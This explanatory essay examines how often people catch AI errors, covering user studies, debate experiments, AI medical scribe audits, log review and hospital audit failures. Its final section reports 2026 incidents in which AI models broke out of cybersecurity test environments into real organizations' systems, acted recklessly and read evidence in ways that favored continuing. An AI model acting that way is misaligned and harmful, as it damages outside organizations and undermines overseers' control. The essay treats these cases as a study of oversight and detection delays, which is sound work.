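Readers can at least reread a text. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that is enough to catch errors. The researchers chose ten questions that a search system had struggled with because only some of the passages it retrieved contained an answer. In such cases a model should sometimes report that it found no answer, but it may generate a plausible one instead. To imitate this, the researchers wrote a correct and a false answer to each question and showed each answer with or without a source. The sources attached to false answers didn't support them.

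One question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina. The false answer was the Penedès region of Catalonia, which doesn't produce Malbec. It contained the phrase "exceptional Malbec wine production" and a link to a real page about wine tours in Penedès.

The 96 participants were US crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each rated ten answers on four-point scales and could open any source. Most ratings were 3 or 4, regardless of the answer's quality. Neither the planted errors nor the missing and useless sources significantly reduced the workers' confidence in an answer or their satisfaction with it. Workers who knew more about a topic weren't significantly better at telling the versions apart.

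Workers in the study by Łajewska and colleagues probably noticed some of the planted factual errors, but not enough of them to make the false answers less satisfying on average. The researchers' conclusion that users can't recognize factual errors is therefore slightly too strong. They write that no effect was significant, but their results table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of the errors on how correct the answers seemed, which is significant by their own threshold. The effect also varied between questions. The researchers deliberately kept the errors easy to detect, and they expect real ones to be harder.

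Bias was easier to see. In a second study, 27 workers read answers about debated subjects, such as what the Watergate scandal did to Richard Nixon's legacy. A balanced version covered both Nixon's disgrace and the later recovery of his reputation, and a one-sided version covered only the disgrace. Workers rated the one-sided answers as less diverse, less balanced and less satisfying. The questionnaire included direct questions about balance and diversity, which gave them some help.

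In both studies, satisfaction followed what people believed about an answer. It correlated at 0.63 with how correct workers thought the answer was, and at 0.79 with how balanced they thought it was. Workers could see imbalance but mostly couldn't see errors, so only imbalance made them less satisfied. This is a problem for companies that use satisfaction ratings to judge or train their models.

In real conversations, a reader with doubts can also question the assistant. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to sort 368,644 user replies from two collections of chatbot conversations, all responding to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these replies. The rest continued the conversation without doing either, though some may have checked elsewhere, and the count leaves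 out everyone who stopped replying.

About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. In a small audit, a third of the phrases the software had detected were not appeals to authority, which would lower the 32% to about 21%. The 1.33% almost certainly understates how many answers had links users could click, because the saved conversations don't preserve every link. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in these collections have a written address, whereas Strauss and colleagues found clickable sources with 89% of the answers from its Sonar model. Still, a phrase such as "experts recommend" doesn't give a reader a source to open. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned and disputed answers with such language more often than other answers, so it doesn't seem to stop users from expressing doubts.

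Users objected much more often in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. Conversations like these made up 14% of those about technical help and 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that bad technical advice often fails at once. The program crashes, and the user comes back to complain. A user given the wrong refund deadline gets no such signal until the company rejects the claim.

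We can't tell from the study whether the users' doubts were justified. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check unless the assistant then produces its source, because the question goes back to the system that made the mistake.

### Judges who cannot see the passage

Researchers who study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, have put people in almost the same position as the caller. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, a judge had to answer a question about a text without being able to read it. In a "debate", two debaters who had read the text argued for opposing answers. In a "consultancy", a single adviser argued for one answer, and the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

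*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models of different strengths as advisers. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models and so became less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). The 2024 models were much weaker than today's.

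Quotations matter in this setup because they are the only part of the hidden text the judge sees. An adviser could make one up, so a quotation is much stronger evidence if software or another person has checked that it appears in the text. Even then, the adviser chooses what to quote. If the train assistant supported its answer by quoting the 28-day limit for disrupted trains, the quotation would pass the check, but an opponent who had read the page could quote the heading above it.

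*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares these results with later ones. Debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser in mathematics, coding and logic, which suggests that it helps most when the judge lacks decisive evidence. The paper also argues that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse makes the single adviser look worse than it is. This objection matters for help lines because train companies do not instruct their assistants to argue for the wrong deadline in half of their calls.

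More recent experiments have tested people who bring their own beliefs to a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 claims improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The paper also says the benefit of debate carried over to related subtopics, but that increase was not statistically significant.

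People in the 2026 experiment were still wrong about two times in five after hearing both sides, and a caller to a help line hears only one side. The caller could ask a second assistant, but if it draws on the same outdated page, it will give the same wrong deadline and make the error more convincing.

### Which errors show on the surface

Contradictions are the easiest errors to catch from the answer alone, because the answer contains both conflicting statements. The NewsGuard report by Blachez and colleagues contains one. Its opening paragraph gives the failure rates on hostile prompts as 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, but a later paragraph swaps them. A careful reader can see that one version must be wrong and can work out that it is the first, because only the later version fits the totals of 13 and 14. A listener would struggle to do either. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment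 were also less ready to accept wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves.

People notice an implausible claim only if they know enough about the subject to doubt it. A refund period of 28 years would make any passenger suspicious. The idea of feeding a wolf should make most adults suspicious too, yet false answers still scored above 5 out of 7 on average.

Readers can also spot some gaps in an answer. They expect a political controversy to have more than one side, so they notice when an answer gives only one. A passenger who asks when the refund period ends will notice if the answer gives no date. But a passenger who asks only whether the ticket is refundable may never learn that there is a deadline.

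People without the right training can miss errors even when they are in plain view. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience used ChatGPT to make charts. The charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws, all visible on the screen, but participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 and their confidence at 3.73. Several trusted the charts because they looked clear. Participants mostly reacted only when something seemed wrong.

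A **plausible false detail**, such as 28 days or a Catalan Malbec, gives no such warning, because it fits the rest of the answer and is worded like a true detail. The passenger can catch the wrong deadline only if they already know the rule or look it up elsewhere. Plausible false details may make up a larger share of errors as models improve, because a developer can find contradictions and absurdities just by reading the answers but needs to know the rule to find a wrong deadline.

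## Do doctors catch the errors in AI-written medical notes?

A doctor reading an AI-written note about a visit is better placed to catch errors than the caller who hears "28 days", because the doctor took part in the conversation the note describes. The patient, whose later care may depend on the note, relies on the doctor to correct it before signing. AI scribes are therefore a good test of whether a professional between the model and the end user can catch the model's errors. Researchers have counted the errors in scribes' drafts several times, but nobody seems to have measured how many of those errors doctors catch, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

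### From the recording to the signature

An AI scribe records and transcribes the visit, then drafts a note. The doctor makes any changes and signs the note, which then becomes part of the patient's record. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, cites a comparison in which the draft for a 15-minute visit was ready in about a minute. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

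Anyone with access to the audio of a visit can compare the note with what was said. But Dartmouth Health and UC Davis Health delete the audio soon after the visit, so it will usually be gone by the patient's next appointment. These two hospital systems may not be typical. Once the audio is gone, people who weren't in the room can check the note only if someone has kept the transcript.

A transcript is also weaker evidence than the audio. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products for primary care and found that none consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes. Most of the transcript errors were repeated or missing words that didn't affect the overall content. But if a transcript names the wrong drug and the audio no longer exists, a reader can't tell whether the doctor misspoke or the software transcribed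 the name incorrectly.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health volunteered to try an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes for them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the doctors' ratings of 356 of those drafts. For each draft, the doctors recorded whether the scribe had left out something they would have included, invented something, misused something somebody had said, or shown bias. They then rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

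The paper's main result is that 94.7% of the drafts had no significant errors, meaning errors rated 4 or 5. The other 19 drafts contained 23 such errors. One was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the doctor's plan, and another was leaving out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. Some lower-rated errors also sound serious. A draft that wrongly stated that a patient was taking methadone received a 3, and one that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's received a 2.

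The doctors found at least one problem in 32% of the drafts. Omissions were the most common problem (18% of drafts), followed by invented information (11.5%) and misused remarks (9.3%).

All these figures describe drafts, and the pilot didn't measure how many errors remained after the doctors signed the notes. It also counted only the errors that the doctors noticed, so a doctor who missed every error would have given the scribe a perfect score. The doctors were early adopters, and most of them rated fewer than the 20 drafts Taylor and colleagues had asked for.

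### Why the error rate runs from 28% to 97%

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations instead of relying on what doctors noticed. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these consultations, 57 were recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 came from a collection of American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

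AI models did most of the checking, in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error in 11 of the readings and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. Fox and colleagues kept the 5,898 with medium or high ratings.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 findings.

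The same mistake could turn up in several readings, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. These appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The share of notes with errors was 21% for one product and about 40% for each of the other two, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because the first received transcripts while the others worked from audio.

These were the five largest groups of findings:

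| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | The note gives half the dose of paracetamol that the clinician prescribed |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Missing diagnosis (one product only) | 53 | The note has the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
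| Examination that never happened | 42 | After a telephone call, the note describes a rash as if the clinician had examined it |

Some of these errors could affect treatment. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Another doctor could then withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, two products' notes recorded the thumb splint as part of the treatment.

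The setup probably inflated the counts of some kinds of error, because the scribes had no patient records. A scribe with access to the record wouldn't have to guess a patient's name or sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues also chose the mixture of consultations, and the share ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from.

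The instructions to the checker mattered even more than the mixture. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and compared four standards of review:

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% |
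| Claude Opus 5, told to be lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction told the model to accept any error, even a minor or arguable one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The notes, transcripts and candidate errors stayed the same. So almost every note contained something worth correcting, but fewer than a third contained an error that could not be explained away despite a determined attempt.

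Two clinicians reviewed samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. One, an author of the paper, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be errors. This suggests that the strict standard leaves out many errors clinicians would consider real. Fox and colleagues point out that clinicians asked to check suspected errors may also tend to accept them.

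The UC Davis pilot produced a similar range of figures, and an advertisement or a critical news story about the scribe could quote any of them. About 5% of the drafts had errors that the doctors considered dangerous, and about 32% had some error. Doctors changed at least one word in 85% of the notes for which the scribe's vendor supplied editing data.

The number of omissions found depends especially on the method. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in Fox's count but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits that used human reviewers. The strict panel accepted only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared under another heading. Fox and colleagues found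 an omission in 15.4% of notes, which is close to the UC Davis result.

### Comparisons with clinicians and a government's test

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Eleven AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits. According to NEJM Clinician, three clinicians wrote a note for each visit, and six raters scored every note without knowing who or what had written it.

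Raters scored the AI notes lower than the human notes on all ten qualities they assessed, especially thoroughness, organization and usefulness. For a heart failure visit, the human notes scored 38.4 and the AI notes 32.8, epocrates reports. The AI scribes had particular trouble with background noise and speakers wearing masks, according to The Hospitalist.

The human writers may have had an easier job than a doctor in a busy clinic, because they worked from a recording and had no patient to examine. The rating scale also did poorly in an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, where two ratings of the same emergency department notes barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect). A bigger problem for judging sign-off is that the comparison was between AI drafts and notes that people had finished, and a draft that a doctor has corrected could be better than either.

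Doctors' notes are also an imperfect standard of accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes about the same visits.

Ontario tested scribes before it approved them for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. All 20 had made some kind of error:

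- Nine had fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve had written down a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These figures count the products that made each kind of error at least once, so we can't use them to estimate what share of notes would contain one. The vendors also produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but a vendor could have run the recording through its product several times and submitted the best result. If any did, their products may do worse in ordinary use.

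The errors had little effect on which vendors won approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could have scored zero on it and still qualified. When the audit came out, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). His defense assumes that doctors will notice the kinds of errors the evaluators found.

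### What doctors change before they sign

The best direct evidence that doctors catch errors comes from their edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight people compared AI drafts with clinicians' revisions from 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, including orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). They changed terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) less often. Clinicians do catch some errors, since correcting factual discrepancies was one of the main types of edit. Other edits added specialist detail or made the note express how certain the clinician was about a diagnosis.

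*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians put more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details when their notes faced closer scrutiny over billing or legal risk. This is some evidence that professionals check more when the stakes are higher. The experiments on clicking sources couldn't show this for ordinary users. Some clinicians used the AI scribe only for the sections of a note they considered reliable.

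In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor could supply note-level editing data for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with individual doctors' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe had written them.

Medical Economics (2026) mentions the unedited notes in a warning that doctors may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. But the doctors had no concerns about two thirds of the drafts they rated, so some notes may have needed no changes. The pilot doesn't report whether any of the 143 notes contained an error. An edited note can still be wrong, for example if the doctor rewrites a clumsy sentence but overlooks a wrong dose in the next one. The share of words changed is therefore a poor measure of how well doctors check the notes.

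Doctors' own reports of errors vary almost as much. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes. 41% said they corrected nearly every note, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of notes, and 16% corrected 10% or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but the survey could not count the errors they missed.

The evidence is more encouraging for an older technology, speech recognition software. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from this software from 63.6% to 7.8%. If reviewers did as well with AI scribes, about one error in eight would remain. But scribe errors may be harder to spot. Speech recognition often puts an odd word in a sentence, whereas a scribe writes the whole sentence, so an invented date or examination can fit perfectly.

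### Automation bias and the doctor's memory

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may affect how doctors sign off on notes. Most drafts are good, so careful reading usually turns up nothing important. Doctors with little time may then read less carefully and miss a serious error. In the UC Davis pilot, doctors rated about one draft in 19 as containing a serious error. A doctor with 20 visits a day would see about one such draft a day, which might be often enough to stay alert. If newer scribes make fewer serious errors, doctors may have less reason to read closely.

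*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

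Many of the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion even though they had the source, the mammogram, in front of them. Professionals who can see the source may therefore still not use it well. But interpreting a mammogram is harder than checking whether a note contains the right drug, and the review found no study that directly tested whether generative models make automation bias more likely.

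*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. Most of these users wrote letters and discharge summaries with ChatGPT. On average, the 56 said they checked 70% of the AI's outputs line by line. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less (a modest correlation of −0.31). Almost two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. People may overstate how much they check, and the survey can't show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who check more find more errors and lose trust.

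The main reply to the argument from automation bias is that the doctor took part in the visit. A doctor who spoke to a patient by phone knows that no physical examination took place, and a doctor who prescribed one drug should notice if the plan lists another. The radiologists did not already know the right answer in this way. Doctors may also remember things that a recording could not contain. One clinician told TechTarget that scribes leave out body language and hesitation because they work only from what people say aloud.

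Memory helps doctors least with omissions, because they have to recall a fact that nothing on the screen brings to mind, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Sorin and Klang (2026) write in *AI Scribe Safety* that "notes do not show omissions". Doctors do catch some omissions, though. They were the most common problem in the UC Davis pilot, where doctors noticed them in 18% of drafts. The survey question may have helped by asking specifically about missing information, a prompt doctors don't get when they sign an ordinary note.

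Doctors may also forget details of a visit before they check the draft. The UC Davis doctors usually rated a draft on the day of the visit, after a median of 3.9 hours, but they rated a quarter of the drafts more than 21 hours after the visit. By then, a doctor will probably still remember the diagnosis but may not remember whether the patient's mother or grandmother had cancer, a detail that one scribe in Fox's audit got wrong.

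Doctors can also misremember visits, as the earlier comparison of their own notes with recordings suggests. If an AI scribe adds an examination that the doctor usually performs but skipped this time, the doctor may believe it took place.

Doctors could protect their memory of a visit from the AI draft by writing something before they read it. Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) had medical students write their own notes before seeing an AI version, then combine the two. The quality of the notes changed little, but the students' descriptions of the patient's main complaint got slightly worse, probably because the AI notes often left out how long the symptoms had lasted. Even students who had just written their own account seem to have carried some of the AI's omissions into the combined notes. Writing a full note first would also defeat the purpose of an AI scribe for practicing doctors, but they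 could quickly jot down the diagnosis, the prescriptions and the next steps.

### What happens when researchers plant the errors

To measure how many errors doctors catch, researchers need to know which errors are there. In a 2025 study described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues tested doctors on AI-written replies to patients instead of medical notes. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply to edit and send. The researchers knew that four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

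On average, the 20 doctors failed to correct two thirds of the four faulty replies. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty reply, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

This result is worrying, but the experiment was a simulation. The doctors had not met or spoken with the patients, so they lacked the memory of a conversation that should help them catch errors in a scribe's note. They also knew that no real patient would receive the reply.

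There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with scribe notes. Fox and colleagues planted traps in 30 of the consultations they wrote, but only to test whether the scribes would make mistakes. They say their audit didn't measure what a signing clinician would catch, and they call a study of this the obvious next step. Researchers could have doctors see actors as patients, insert a few errors into the resulting drafts, and count how many remained after the doctors signed. With the audio of each visit, they could also check whether the doctors had added mistakes.

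If serious errors were as common in all 7,545 UC Davis drafts as in the ones doctors rated, roughly 400 drafts contained one. If the doctors missed two thirds of these, as with the patient messages, about 270 signed notes would still have contained a serious error. If they missed one in eight, as in the comparison with speech recognition, about 50 would have. The actual number could be outside this range, because the doctors probably overlooked some serious errors when they rated the drafts.

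### What depends on the signature

Regulators already give the doctor's review a lot of weight. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device. According to Fox and colleagues, that decision rests on the clinician's review. Ontario issued guidelines that tell doctors to review the notes, but didn't require the software to make them confirm that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended adding this step. Confirmation would make it clear who was responsible, but doctors can click a button without reading the note. (Police officers who sign AI-written reports are in a similar position.)

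After the doctor signs the note, other people may treat it as fact. Sorin and Klang describe how an error can be copied into later notes, summarized in a referral, and used as a source by another AI system. If the scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. Sorin and Klang argue that researchers should follow errors from the visit through the signed note and into later care, which none of the audits described here did.

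## How many logs are read, and how soon

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note has usually at least looked at it. The operator of a phone line or an app checks conversations later, if at all, and its staff can read only some of them. For a train company to catch a wrong refund deadline this way, it has to keep the log, somebody has to read it, and the reader has to realize that "28 days" is wrong. Most of the available figures are about whether companies keep logs. Far fewer are about how many logs people read, and almost none are about how often readers recognize an error.

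### What share of conversations anyone reads

LangChain collected 1,340 survey responses for its *State of Agent Engineering* report in November and December 2025, mostly from people who build or manage AI agents. The company sells LangSmith, a tool for recording and evaluating what agents do.

| | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
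| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluation in live use | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

About a quarter of the respondents had some form of observability, meaning they could see what their agent was doing, but no detailed tracing. Such a team might know that the assistant answered a call in four seconds but not which passage of the refund rules it used. At least 49% of the teams with agents in production had observability but ran no evaluations in live use. Some of these teams may read logs now and then without calling it evaluation.

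Even the 44.8% doesn't measure the review rate, meaning the share of outputs or logs that someone or something examines after the fact, because a team that scores one conversation in a thousand gives the same answer as a team that scores them all. The figures are also probably too high for an ordinary company. People who answer a survey from a seller of observability tools are probably more interested in observability than most, and 63% of the respondents worked in technology.

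Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation, but this figure also doesn't show how many logs people read. A team could truthfully report relying mainly on human evaluation after reading 50 conversations before launch and none since. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, which might provide the missing number.

Call centre supervisors have sampled recorded conversations for much longer, to assess their staff. Estimates of the share of calls they review by hand run from under 1% to 5% or more. These estimates often come from companies that sell software for analyzing every call, which benefit from a low figure. There seems to be no good independent count. Supervisors may also listen for politeness and whether the employee followed the script, so a call can score well even if the caller was told the wrong deadline.

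These low rates are understandable given the hours that review takes. About a quarter of the deployed agents in Pan's survey had between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. If 10,000 people each have one conversation a day and each conversation takes five minutes to read, reviewing 2% of them takes about 17 hours a day, the work of two full-time employees. With a million users, the same 2% would need more than 200 employees.

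Some operators can avoid the delay by having a person check each output before it goes out. In 15 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, the agent's work could wait, in some cases until an overnight batch. The other five, including voice agents, needed immediate responses. The train company's phone line also has to respond immediately, so nobody can check an answer before the caller hears it, and the caller can't see its source.

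### Hospitals that have to read their logs

Medical record systems in American hospitals log which employee opened which patient's record and when, so that hospitals can find employees who look at records without a reason. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2021) requires hospitals to have procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity", including audit logs. This goes further than the EU AI Act, but the rule doesn't define "regularly", so each hospital has to decide whether that means every day or every few months.

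In late 2012, the Minnesota Department of Health surveyed hospitals and clinics in the state about how they looked for improper access, and 212 responded. Of these, 92% checked in some way. The most common trigger was a patient's complaint, which 87% acted on, while 54% acted on alerts from the record system. Only ten of the 29 hospitals in the sample (34%) used such alerts.

Many facilities also used other methods, such as random audits, which some called an inefficient way to find improper access. The alternatives they named were reading the access logs by hand, which took a lot of staff time, or buying separate auditing software. Privacy officers in focus groups said the automated reports were long and full of false alarms. When asked about obstacles, 57% of the facilities named competing priorities and 46% named a lack of internal processes for monitoring. Alert software has probably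 improved since 2012, but a train company would likely face the other problems too.

*Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs the federal health insurance programs, describes a case at a Florida hospital company. Starting in late 2009, an emergency room employee looked up patients who had been in car accidents and sold their details to the manager of two chiropractic clinics. The hospital fired him in July 2011 for opening the record of a doctor who had been shot dead in one of its parking garages, but it didn't check what else he had opened. The manager then recruited the employee's wife, who also worked at the hospital.

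A month later, a nurse at the hospital complained that a stranger who knew the details of her daughter's traffic accident had phoned to offer a lawyer. The hospital went through the log only after this complaint, and found that someone using the husband's account had viewed information on more than 763,000 patients. His colleagues normally opened about 12,100 records in the same period. The booklet's summary gives the length of the scheme as three years, but the dates in the case, from late 2009 to the autumn of 2011, span about two.

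A monthly count of records per employee would have revealed this without anyone reading the 763,000 entries. The man would have been at the top of the list, with about 63 times the normal number. Understanding the log took more work because employees shared passwords and could log in on several computers at once. The log showed which account was used but not who used it, so the hospital had to match the entries with payroll records to show that the man was at work each time. Likewise, a train company that reads "28 days" in a log can't tell whether that figure is wrong without looking up when the passenger bought the ticket.

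Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in South Florida, had a similar failure. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012 without anyone at Memorial noticing, which exposed the data of 80,000 people. Memorial had identified the lack of regular log review as a risk several times since 2007 in its own risk analyses. In 2017, it paid $5.5 million to settle the case, which covered both the lack of log review and its failure to cancel old access rights.

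Small-scale snooping can last much longer. The HIPAA Journal's *Hospital Employee Discovered to Have Accessed Medical Records Without Authorization* reports that a clerk at Tewksbury Hospital in Massachusetts opened records without a legitimate reason from 2003 until May 2017. The hospital found out because a former patient complained. The clerk looked at more than 1,000 patients' records over those 14 years, or one or two a week. A count of records per employee would not have revealed this, because the clerk needed access to records for work. A reviewer would have had to check whether the clerk had a reason to open each one.

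The law firm Nixon Peabody describes another long case, at the Aultman Health Foundation in Ohio, where an employee may have improperly opened the records of more than 7,000 patients between September 2009 and April 2021. The firm doesn't explain how Aultman found out.

These cases are extreme, and people write about them partly because they lasted so long. The Minnesota report also cites a survey of 70 US healthcare providers in which 30% of breaches were discovered within one to three days. That survey came from Veriphyr, which makes software for detecting improper access. Unlike a refund assistant, snooping employees have a reason to hide what they do. Still, all these organizations had a legal duty to review their logs, and in at least two of the cases a person affected by the problem noticed it before anyone with access to the log did.

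### What two AI companies found, by date

AI companies can read far more logs than a hospital could in 2011, because their own models can do the reading. In 2026, two of them published enough dates to show how long they took to notice serious misbehavior. Their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in which a company has a model attack practice targets to measure its skills. These break-ins did not happen in services for customers, and they are a very different problem from a wrong refund deadline, but the dates are useful because detection delays are rarely public.

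On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test transcripts on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems.

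The search took about a day, after a wait of roughly three months. Anthropic already had the transcripts and could go through 141,006 of them quickly. It started looking because of what had happened at another company. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and the partner who built the tests could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly.

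Random samples would have been a poor substitute. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If employees had read a random 2% of the runs, they would have had about an 11% chance of reading at least one of the six.

Anthropic contacted the three affected organizations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one of the incidents, PyPI, the public repository for Python software, had automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. The removal limited the damage but didn't end the delay in detection, because only Anthropic or its partner could fix the tests.

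The first search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic discovered in August, according to its later assessment. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing, so the investigation helped expose the incident before METR had read anything.

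This failure came from leaving out relevant logs, not from misunderstanding them. A company can review every log on its list and still review none of those left off it. An operator with separate logs for its phone line and app could easily make the same mistake.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. For a company with this much computing power, the number of logs is evidently no longer the main obstacle. But the company has to know what to search for, and software can find a web address much more easily than a deadline that applies to the wrong kind of ticket.

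Reading a transcript promptly also didn't guarantee that Anthropic understood it correctly. In July, the company wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that the models in those same transcripts had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored carrying on. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had said it believed.

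OpenAI had warnings before its incident, according to its technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents use the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

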